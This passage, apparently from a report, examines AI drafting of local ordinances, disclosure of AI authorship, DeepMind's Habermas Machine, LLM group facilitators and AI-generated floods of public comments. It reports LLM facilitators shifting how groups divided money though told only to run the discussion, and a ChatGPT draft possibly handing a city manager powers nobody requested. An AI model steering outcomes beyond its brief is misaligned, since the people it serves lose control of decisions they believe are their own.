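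Some quick drafts don't raise this problem. In November 2025 Spell asked for a policy to comply with Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The council adopted it 4–0 four days later. Only the contact details had changed, according to *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary by the compliance website AI Governance Institute. Unlike a fee schedule, which consists almost entirely of decisions, such a policy mostly restates duties the city already has, so a standard text leaves the council fairly little to decide.

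### The data centre ordinance

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found a draft of rules for DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On 23 December he pasted it into ChatGPT, asked for a Kingsland version, and had one in under a minute. Towns have always borrowed rules from each other, and much of the substance here came from DeKalb's draft, including the noise limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 by night and the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water.

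Two provisions fitted Kingsland less well. The ordinance confined the largest data centres to "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code reportedly has no Heavy Industrial zone. This may have made little practical difference, since the Light Industrial zone does exist, but it suggests that nobody spent the few minutes needed to compare the draft with the city's list of zones.

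The other provision let a developer use an alternative to closed-loop cooling if an engineer certified that it saved as much water and the city manager approved. Tom's Hardware reports that Kingsland normally gives such powers to its Planning Commission or council. The draft may have given Spell this power without his asking for it. The clause moves a decision about the town's water from a body with several members to a single official, and the council should have known that it was voting for that. But a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none, as with the 30-night definition of a short-term rental.

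The council adopted the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said he didn't know who had put it together. Eleven days later a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres, so the city might soon have to apply the new rules.

In April Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) takes its title from the instruction he gave ChatGPT later that day, when he asked it to rework his follow-up email to her. Spell maintains that the law may not have required a hearing, because the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. In early May the city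 published a notice in which he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). He had also drafted the apology with ChatGPT and asked it whether the text looked AI-created. Tovey withdrew his request on 4 May, after the commander of a nearby naval base asked the city to postpone it. On 11 May the council voted 4–0 to rescind the ordinance rather than suspend it, and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

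ChatGPT didn't cause the city to skip the hearing. An official could have put an ordinance written without AI on the agenda in the same way. Haste is also a poor explanation, since eleven weeks passed between the draft and the vote. By skipping the hearing, the city lost a chance for somebody to notice the missing zone or ask about the manager's new power.

In Statesboro, another Georgia city, officials publicly changed the main policy in a similar text, whether or not AI wrote the first draft. The planning commission had unanimously recommended an ordinance that allowed data centres on sites of up to 200 acres. After a city environmental commission and council members asked for changes, the council cut the maximum to 50 acres and strengthened the rules on sound studies. Some members also requested an extra hearing, at which residents objected to data centres of any size, before the council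 approved the text 3–1, as the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens* reports.

Kingsland's data centre ordinance does somewhat better on the four-part test than the water rules. The council had real alternatives, since it could have amended the text or adopted nothing, and it later rescinded the ordinance. Members probably grasped the broad aim but almost certainly didn't understand the reference to a zone that doesn't exist. Residents had no hearing before the vote at which their views could change the text. Objections from outside city hall helped to get the ordinance rescinded within nine weeks, so the public had some control, but only because a few people were paying attention. On answerability, Spell apologised in public, which many officials don't do. Aides have long written apologies for their bosses, so ChatGPT's part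 in this one isn't damning in itself. His question about how the text looked is harder to excuse, because it suggests he wanted readers to believe a person had written it.

### What counted as review

Hsieh showed Spell evidence that entire ordinances had come from ChatGPT. "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review," Spell replied. He also said that if ChatGPT produces something that needs no editing, the city will use it as written.

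Both statements could be true. Two weeks passed between the three-minute session and the council's vote on the water rules, which left time for a longer review, and Gaddy did read the ordinance. A careful reader might also leave a good draft almost unchanged. The adopted texts offer stronger evidence of neglect because they contained a fee the responsible official calls wrong, a zone the city lacks and a distance nobody can account for. These faults resemble the ones people missed most often in the automation bias experiments, where a reviewer had to know the rules behind a figure to catch the error.

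Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions. She thinks smaller governments are under particular pressure because they want to keep up with their peers and adopt the tools before they have rules or training. Kingsland has no documented AI policy, according to the AI Governance Institute, and nobody told the council before its votes that ChatGPT had written the texts. If members had known, they might have asked Spell what he had changed or which figures were his own.

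### Reviewers who draft for a living

Unlike Kingsland, the US House of Representatives has lawyers who can review AI drafts. The lawyers in its Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills, and they now also receive texts that congressional staff and outside groups have written with Claude or ChatGPT. They know what a statute needs and find the faults, which Stan describes as small but consequential, but fixing them takes a long time.

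The office was busy before AI arrived. Its head, Warren Burke, told Congress in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills in the previous two-year Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced, along with 21,484 amendments. At that rate, each of its 78 attorneys would prepare about 195 bills and 138 amendments a year, more than one text every working day.

The office has 59% more attorneys than it did in the Congress of 2019–2021, but their average experience has fallen 22%. Their combined experience is still about a quarter greater than it was then, though 58% of them have served for less than ten years. This matters for AI drafts if reviewers learn to notice missing clauses through years of drafting legislation themselves.

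The claim that repairing a draft takes longer than starting a new one has weaker evidence behind it than Burke's figures do. Owen Dahlkamp of Politico spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, but the claim comes from one unnamed person who has advised it on technology. It isn't based on a timed comparison, and people probably remember the worst drafts most clearly. Four congressional staff members also told Dahlkamp that AI drafting is becoming routine in the House.

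Still, the claim is plausible. A lawyer who drafts from scratch begins with what the member wants. With an AI draft, she has to work out which of sixty clauses the member wanted and which the AI added, then make the ones she keeps fit existing law. AI drafting saves the staff member time because somebody else corrects the draft. Kingsland's drafting may look so fast partly because nobody did that. However, a water ordinance is easier to get right than a federal bill that amends several existing statutes, so a proper review in Kingsland might have taken only an afternoon.

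Better LLMs should reduce the number of repairs. But if they also lead to more drafts than the office can hire lawyers to handle, the House will lose some of its protection, which Kingsland never had.

### Whether anyone was told

The Canadian province of Alberta was more open than Kingsland. Its government announced in advance that AI would draft its Whisky Act, and legal counsel reviewed the text. The announcement gave legislators and distillers a reason to look for choices that no official had made, and counsel was responsible for finding them. This is much better than praising a draft without knowing who wrote it. But it doesn't show how much counsel changed, and a government that publicises an experiment will naturally pick a bill that it expects to cause few problems.

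In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that he presented the text to his colleagues without changing a word or mentioning its origin, and disclosed ChatGPT's role only after they had passed it. The aim was clearly his own, so a person had made the most important choice. But his colleagues accepted the text as a fellow councillor's work and had no particular reason to ask where the details came from.

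Officials ordinarily seem not to disclose their use of AI. Two news organisations in Washington State, Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials. Staff had used ChatGPT for speeches, policy documents and replies to constituents, and to summarise large batches of public comment. Under state guidance, governments should label AI-generated documents, but none of the records the reporters reviewed carried a label, according to HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

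One of the documents was a letter from Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, supporting a grant to the Lummi Nation for someone to help crime victims. About half of its sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output. Lund said that her officials had discussed labelling but that she didn't think it would be necessary, because AI is becoming so common. Her argument is reasonable for a letter of support, since mayors' assistants wrote such letters long before ChatGPT and few recipients think the mayor writes them personally. It is weaker for a text that binds people, because later readers can learn from a label that a person may not have made some of the choices in it.

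A label would have done little about the most serious case in the Washington records, in which a Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one software company, VertexOne, and exclude a rival "without explicitly saying so". Some of ChatGPT's text appeared word for word in the city's requirements. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid $1 million higher than the rival's. It is unclear whether the wording affected the result. The logs show no financial motive, and the employee seems to have believed that research had already identified the best company. The city has begun an independent investigation.

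In Kingsland, officials didn't notice choices that ChatGPT had made, while in Bellingham an employee had made a choice and wanted help hiding it. Anyone reading the prompts would see this difference immediately, but a note saying "drafted with AI" on both documents wouldn't show it.

Arguments about authorship can't be settled without the prompts, because even a perfect AI detector can't show which policies officials chose themselves. In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett ran four of her colleagues' resolutions through an AI detector and announced that AI had written them. Marvin Arrington, who had introduced three of them, would neither confirm nor deny it. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*, he compared AI to staff, attorneys and legislative templates, and pointed out that it doesn't cast a vote. The fourth resolution's sponsor said that the county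 attorney's office reviews all such work.

### Why these cases came to light

Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell handed over everything, so Kingsland has the most complete record, but there is no way to know whether its drafting is better or worse than that of the cities that refused. The Washington reporters likewise concentrated on Bellingham and Everett because those cities answered fastest and most fully, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Most of the logs they received were mundane.

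More than 40% of US public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, according to Transformer. With that many users, a few bad ordinances would turn up even if almost everyone were careful, and careful use gives reporters little to write about. Matt Justice, the town manager of Signal Mountain, Tennessee, regularly drafts ordinances with ChatGPT, including ones that set fees. He regards the output as a starting point that people must edit and verify, according to Govlaunch's *Signal Mountain, TN leverages AI to streamline policy and hiring processes*, a short entry in a directory of local government projects. This is his own account, and nobody has published his logs, but he describes using the same tool as in Kingsland for the same kind of text, with an added editing step.

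The cases show that a council can take every formal step and still adopt figures that no official recognises, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more often with AI. People also miss faults in ordinary bills, as they did with Estonia's casino tax, and a tired city manager copying DeKalb's draft by hand could easily have left the Heavy Industrial zone in. Kingsland would be a good place to test whether AI makes a difference, because Spell was city manager there for nine years before his ChatGPT history begins. Someone could count the wrong fees and missing zones in the ordinances from those years too.

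## AI that writes a group's common statement

Kingsland's water rules began with one sentence from one official. An AI can also start with paragraphs from many people and look for a group statement, meaning wording that all of them would endorse. Citizens' assemblies, residents' associations and party committees have always needed somebody to write such statements, and the writer can slant them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind gave the job to a system they call the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who put public argument among equals at the centre of his theory of democracy.

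### How the Habermas Machine works

A session starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Up to five people, who never talk to each other, each write a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.

The next step uses two LLMs. One, the generative model, writes a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine the opinions in the paragraphs in different ways. The other, the reward model, uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate. Software then ranks the candidates for each person by predicted agreement and counts the rankings as if they were votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this a simulated election.

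The members then rank the best candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses these critiques to produce revised candidates in the same way. The cycle could repeat many times, but the 2024 experiments stopped after one round of critiques, which took about 15 minutes per question.

| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Write an opinion | Each member |
| Write the candidate statements | Generative model |
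| Rank the candidates on each member's behalf | Reward model, by prediction |
| Count the predicted rankings | Software |
| Rank the few candidates that survive | Each member |
| Count the real rankings | Software |
| Criticise the winner | Each member |
| Write, rank and select revised statements | Models, software and members, as in the first round |
| Choose between the first winner and the revised one | Each member |

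Each round therefore contains two elections, and the members vote only in the second. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that in the first, the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. The first election sets the agenda, because it decides which statements the members will see. A member can use her critique to ask for something different, but she can't vote for a statement that the system has already eliminated based on its predictions.

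The quality of the predictions matters a great deal, then. The LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine* describes how the researchers trained the reward model. Participants ranked four statements at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking down into pairs. The model learned to score statements so that the gap between two scores predicts which one a person will prefer. Under the formula it uses, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she prefers statement A to statement B is

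1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52%, which is little better than tossing a coin. Her predicted ranking puts A above B in both cases, so a near-guess counts for as much in the simulated election as a confident prediction.

This reward model was small even for its time, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an LLM). It still predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose LLM that was given only written instructions. Newer LLMs may have closed that gap. But when the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election mattered most for producing statements that people strongly endorsed. A clerk who pastes forty letters into a chatbot and asks for the common ground gets a generated statement without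 the predicted rankings or the simulated election.

The software counts both sets of rankings with the Schulze method. A candidate that beats every other in a straight majority comparison wins. The method also works when the majorities form a circle, as they did on the rental council. Suppose seven people vote: three rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of five, while C's direct win over A has a strength of four, so A wins.

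According to the explainer, the designers chose this method partly because it is hard to manipulate by tactical voting and because adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change the result. The second property is useful when one LLM has written 32 candidates and several are nearly the same.

### Five people, three statements

The counting rule and the predictions can each change the result, which is easiest to see in a small case. Five residents have written about holiday lets, and the generative model has produced three statements:

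- A: cap every holiday let at 60 nights a year.
- B: license every let, and cap nights only on streets that already have many.
- C: set no cap, but raise the fines for noise.

The reward model predicts that three residents rank the statements A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, and two of the five residents get the statement they like least. A rule that protects the worst-off member would instead choose the statement whose lowest ranking is highest. B wins under that rule because everyone ranks it second, while A and C each come last for someone.

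The residents' views are the same in both cases, and only the designer's choice of rule differs. A 2022 version of the system used several rules, ranging from averaging everyone's predicted agreement to counting only the most dissatisfied member, an approach named after the philosopher John Rawls. Tessler and colleagues prefer counting rankings, because averaging treats different people's strength of feeling as comparable and rewards those who exaggerate. They see the counting rule as a visible setting that a community could adjust to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over a chatbot, which has no such setting, provided that somebody asks the community how to set it.

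Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts the ranking of one of the three residents in the majority. She ranks the statements A, B, C, but because she wrote warmly about licences, the model predicts B, A, C. B now beats A by three to two and still beats C, so B wins. The model got 14 of 15 predictions right (three pairs of statements for each of five residents), but the group would still get a statement that it would have rejected in favour of A.

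This mistake happens not to change the result under the worst-off rule, but others would. If the model had predicted the ranking A, C, B for the same resident, A would have kept its majority, but every statement would have been somebody's last choice, so the worst-off rule would have produced a three-way tie.

If the residents see both A and B, they can correct the error by voting. If they see only B, they will probably approve of it, since it is nobody's least favourite, and the high approval score will hide that the majority wanted something else.

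Such errors may affect some people more than others. Tessler and colleagues compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot paper, and warn that LLMs' predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and having the system ask a question when its prediction is uncertain. Both ideas would bring a predicted vote closer to a real one, but few people would check a full ranking of 32 candidates.

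### What the experiments found

Altogether 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. The main experiments used convenience samples, meaning people who happened to be available on a crowdsourcing website. These included the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system, among whom over-65s were underrepresented. Only a virtual citizens' assembly was representative of the country, although Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes all the participants as a representative sample. The assembly had 200 members, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, and the Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, helped to recruit them. The results that follow come from the convenience samples, and the assembly tested whether they would hold in a representative one.

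**Comparison with human mediators.** Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%, a modest lead. According to the explainer, human mediators increased agreement within their groups by about as much as the AI did. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. That gap would grow with the size of the group, because a person can absorb five opinions fairly easily but not a thousand.

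Statements revised after the critique round got more approval than the first ones. The improvement remained when the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had spent, which might itself have made them like the text more.

Groups were less divided after a session than before it. A comparison group who only read each other's opinions did not converge in the same way, which suggests that the group statement helped reduce division. In the citizens' assembly, separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. Good reasons may have persuaded different people alike, or the LLM may have pushed all the groups the same way. The researchers found no statistical relationship between slant in the statements and changes in people's opinions.

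**Minorities.** The researchers measured how much each side contributed to a statement by converting opinions and statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A minority's views had about as much weight in the first statement as its share of the group, and more after the critiques. A plausible explanation, reported by Data Phoenix, is that people in the minority were the most likely to object to the first statement, and the revision responded to their objections. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often includes ideas that neither side started with.

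Sharoff notes that support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. A minority can therefore get more than its share of the text and still lose members by the end of the session. That isn't necessarily unfair, since people are entitled to change their minds, but an organiser who checks only the text would miss the change in support.

One session from the paper's supplementary material, which the explainer retells, shows how this can happen. Five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement was mostly against it and proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion. None of the five had raised that idea, so the system had found a new option, as Lazar and Manuali hoped LLMs would. Four of the five came to agree that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed but had stopped contributing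 by the critique round, so the system revised the group statement without that person's criticism.

In surveys afterwards, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwelcome pressure. But they had nothing to lose, and Tessler and colleagues ask whether people with real political stakes would take part in good faith or learn to misstate their opinions to shift the statement. Later experiments with LLMs that join the conversation have also shown that participants' impressions are a doubtful guide to how an AI has affected a discussion.

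### Facilitators that shift the result

A facilitator helps a group discuss and leaves the decision to the group. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, tested whether LLMs could do this. Groups of three strangers had five minutes to discuss by text how to split a budget among three charities. Each person proposed a split before and after the discussion, and the researchers measured how much closer the three proposals had moved. The study used real money, $7,200 across nine charities, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where it went.

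The first study, with 204 people, compared three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) with the same brief instructions. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. In one round it mainly summarised the discussion, in another it followed a set of principles for countering problems such as premature agreement, and in a third the group had no facilitator. Only the second study can show whether a facilitator is better than none. Neither strategy significantly increased agreement compared with having no facilitator. The rules already gave people a reason to agree, so a facilitator may have had little to add.

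The facilitators shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, although their instructions were about how to run the discussion. A measure of agreement can't detect this, because three people who would have settled on about 40% for a charity might settle on about 45% instead and agree with each other just as closely. The finding came from an exploratory analysis rather than one of the study's planned questions, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, it is a real example of a drafter that has no goal of its own but still narrows the result.

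Participants nevertheless preferred to have a facilitator, most often saying that it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, some people still dominated as much as before, and participants wrote slightly less overall. Survey ratings of how equally everyone had taken part didn't improve either. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

People trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money. They may have liked having a facilitator keep order, so this doesn't show that they trusted the process because it steered them. But if a council surveys residents after an AI-run meeting and finds that they trusted the process, it still doesn't know whether the AI influenced the outcome.

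Another experiment had a much better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Everybody knew four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to somebody else, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups are known to be bad at this because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

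After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70, and it had no access to the candidates' ratings. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to members privately in others. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when it wrote to everyone and when it wrote privately. The groups in which it wrote to everyone also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

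Facilitated groups were also much more likely to reach a unanimous decision. Some of that extra agreement may have been on the wrong candidate, since a facilitator that helps people agree can also help them agree on something false. As in the charity studies, the LLM did not make people's contributions more equal in length.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The hiring task had a correct answer that people could find by sharing facts, while no fact determines how much a refugee charity should get compared with an environmental one. Córdova and colleagues also used a different LLM and gave groups at least five minutes, whereas the charity groups had at most five. Still, local decisions usually involve both kinds of question. Getting a quiet resident to mention which street floods would be a good reason to use an LLM, but the same LLM could then shift how much the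 meeting decides to spend on drains, which would be hard for anyone in the room to notice.

### The objection that agreement is the wrong goal

The Habermas Machine's philosophical critics would object to it even if it predicted everyone perfectly. Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), arguing that deliberation means people giving each other reasons and answering the reasons they receive. Participants in the Habermas Machine write twice and rank twice, always alone (the 2024 paper also lists a final choice between two statements). A participant who changes her mind does so after reading wording that an algorithm selected because she would probably accept it, without hearing another participant defend the other view.

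His second complaint is about the system's goal, which is to find the statement with the most support. Its design doesn't allow for the result that two sides can't be reconciled. He also thinks its name rests on a misreading of Habermas, whom the designers cite for the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wants people to be open to agreement when they argue, but calls consensus itself "unattainable" and insists that every outcome must stay open to challenge.

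He also objects that an LLM generated the discussion questions from examples the designers had written, and that the designers then removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. This criticism applies more to the experiments than to the system, and he accepts that a group could choose its own questions. His criticism that the system simply maximises total satisfaction fits the 2022 version better than the later one, which counts rankings.

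Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral outlook. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more broadly, in Zaghouani's summary, that treating democracy's difficulties as technical problems depoliticises them and bypasses the organisations that normally speak for people. A tenants' union that negotiates with a landlords' association has members, a memory of past dealings and the ability to put pressure on the landlords next year, all of which five strangers who each write a paragraph lack.

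The system's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), have answered some of this, but only indirectly, because the first version of their essay appeared before Volpe's and Palomo Hernández's articles. They say that common ground need not mean full agreement, and that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They describe the system's output as a non-binding proposal for people to criticise, approve or reject. They also see advantages in keeping people apart, as human mediators sometimes do, because participants may be franker when nobody can judge them for their opinions. They concede that this loses some of the trust and empathy that people can build face to face, and say that nobody yet knows whether a policy needs these to last.

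The first reply is good in principle. In the holiday-let example, a fourth statement could say that all five residents want quieter streets, three want a cap and two don't. A council would learn more from that than from B. But the system would select it only if the reward model predicted that people would rank it highly, and the generative model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly. People may well prefer a statement that sounds united. Tessler and colleagues also worry that in very large groups, the search for endorsement could produce short, bland statements that say almost nothing.

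Zaghouani therefore proposes that each candidate statement include a line naming the conflicts that remain. The software would score candidates on predicted support and on how well they covered the main viewpoints and minority positions, and subtract points for leaving out important criticisms. He also suggests removing one person's contribution, generating the text again and seeing which clauses change. This is close to the test of responsiveness in the first section, applied to one participant at a time. It would let participants find out how their own contributions affected the result, which those in the 2024 experiments could not do. The proposal is so far only a design, and choosing the weights in the score would be another political decision.

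The objection that people never meet is harder to answer, because it concerns what the system leaves out. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) acknowledges that writing critiques pushes people to think about their reasons, but calls the result "a very controlled form of deliberation". An essay on the Communications of the ACM's blog similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. On this view, people find out what they think by having to defend it, rather than arriving with finished preferences for a system to combine. This is a reason for participation that arguments about better decisions or equal rights don't fully cover.

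Ordinary meetings often fail at this too. Loud people dominate them, many residents can't come, and a human facilitator chooses whose point to write on the flip chart. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that many of his criticisms apply to other forms of organised deliberation, although he thinks AI makes the problems worse. The Habermas Machine compares better with a consultation in which a clerk skims the letters than with a good citizens' assembly that meets over several weekends. It could also play a smaller role in such an assembly by drafting a statement for a human facilitator to edit after people have talked.

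Much then depends on the designers' claim that the output is only a proposal. Suppose the five residents' statement reaches the council as a finished paragraph with 80% support. The councillors can still reject it, but they would have to explain why they were overruling the public. The residents also produced the statement without debating each other, so there was no argument for the councillors to hear. If the resident who disagreed has stopped contributing, there may be nobody in the room who can say what the objection was.

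## Whether minority and unheard views survive summarising

A town can lose people's views at several points while producing a text, including when a resident stops contributing before the last round. Suppose 5,000 people answer a council's consultation on holiday lets, and 100 of them clean the flats for a living and fear for their jobs. Other cleaners never answer, because they work long shifts or expect the council to ignore them. A summary may then group the 100 answers with those from estate agents under "economic impact". Even if councillors do read about the cleaners, they may still vote for a cap that puts the cleaners out of work.

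Only the last of these is a normal part of democracy. The council has to adopt one ordinance, and a minority that made its case and lost the vote has usually lost fairly, but cleaners who never answered, or whose answers the summary reduced to a heading, had no chance to persuade anyone.

### Who takes part

An LLM can turn a cleaner's rough notes into a formal letter, or explain the consultation document to her in Portuguese. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, lists translation, captioning and plain-language summaries among the tools that could bring in people whom meetings tend to exclude, though he calls the early evidence mixed. AI also makes long answers easier to analyse, so officials have less reason to avoid open questions. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long answers about a land-use dispute. Weinberg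 thinks a city government could not have done this before.

Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment in Germany in which some respondents read about public deliberation with AI doing tasks such as moderation, and others read about people doing the same tasks. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Their reluctance depended on what they already thought of AI, which makes it hard to correct through recruitment. A council that attracts too few young people can recruit more of them, but it has no register of residents who distrust AI. The experiment measured stated willingness, so the effect on actual attendance might be smaller.

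For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 144 people discussed the workings and risks of Consult, the British government's tool for sorting consultation responses. Afterwards, 67% agreed that it would benefit the consultation process. Anyone put off by the subject would probably have declined to take part.

Some people attend a discussion but keep quiet. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with a majority of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed questions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, an LLM posted a question that challenged the emerging consensus after every eight messages. In another, the junior could also send the LLM private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors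 couldn't tell which posts had come from the junior, so they couldn't punish the junior for dissenting.

The LLM's own challenges made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. With the private channel, juniors contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Perhaps it is discouraging to watch three seniors dismiss your argument because they think a chatbot made it. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of rewording may obscure or discount human dissent. It also prevents anyone from asking the dissenter a follow-up question. The study had only 24 groups, so the result needs repeating, but for now a committee has better grounds for asking an LLM to challenge its draft openly than for letting members speak through the LLM in secret.

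### Comments from people who never wrote

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's main air pollution authority was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing emails, apparently from an AI-powered campaigning platform, and rejected the plan. Its agenda items usually attract a handful of public comments. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, reports that the authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had written nothing. These denials don't establish how many of the emails were false, since other senders may have agreed to add their names. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

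Such a flood harms small groups even when the letters are about something else. The cleaners are 2% of 5,000 respondents, but another 20,000 machine-written letters about tourism would reduce their share to 0.4%.

California's answer, Senate Bill 1159, passed its final votes by 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January after they are signed, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the text. SB 1159 excludes AI systems from "person" and similar terms in seven laws on matters such as public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent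 with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The definition may change little because, according to the committee's analysis, no agency was treating AI as a person anyway. The ban on impersonation, added by amendment, fits the air pollution case much better. Both depend on someone finding out who wrote what. The law lets agencies use detection tools, but these can at best show whether AI produced the wording. They could flag the cleaner who used AI to help with her English but miss a consultant who paid people to type.

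Two groups opposed the bill for related reasons. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately identify machine-written comments without intruding on commenters' privacy, even though people may legally comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a real person an AI and ignore her. It also worried about the effect on reporters and researchers who use AI to send records requests to many agencies at once. The Kingsland ordinances came to light through requests on that scale, whether or not AI drafted them.

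Officials could make floods of letters less useful by weighing arguments instead of counting letters, since copies add no new arguments. But then a genuine petition from 20,000 residents would count for no more than one well-written letter, and a council ought to know how many people care. Contacting a random sample of senders, as the air authority's staff did, at least helps to distinguish a flood from a genuine petition.

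### How software groups opinions

On Polis, an open-source platform that the Taiwanese participation scheme vTaiwan has used, participants write short statements and anonymously agree or disagree with other people's. The software places people who voted similarly close together and looks for groups. The statements stay in their writers' own words, so no paraphrase softens them.

Software can also use the groups to stop a majority from swamping everyone else, by multiplying the share who agree in each group. In this invented example, one group has 900 members and the other has 100:

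| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban new holiday lets | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 |
| License every let | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The ban ranks first by a simple count, but licensing ranks first when the two groups' levels of support are multiplied, because a statement then needs support in both groups to score well. This method protects only groups that the software has identified. If the cleaners vote with the landlords on nine statements out of ten and differ only on job losses, the software will probably place them among the landlords.

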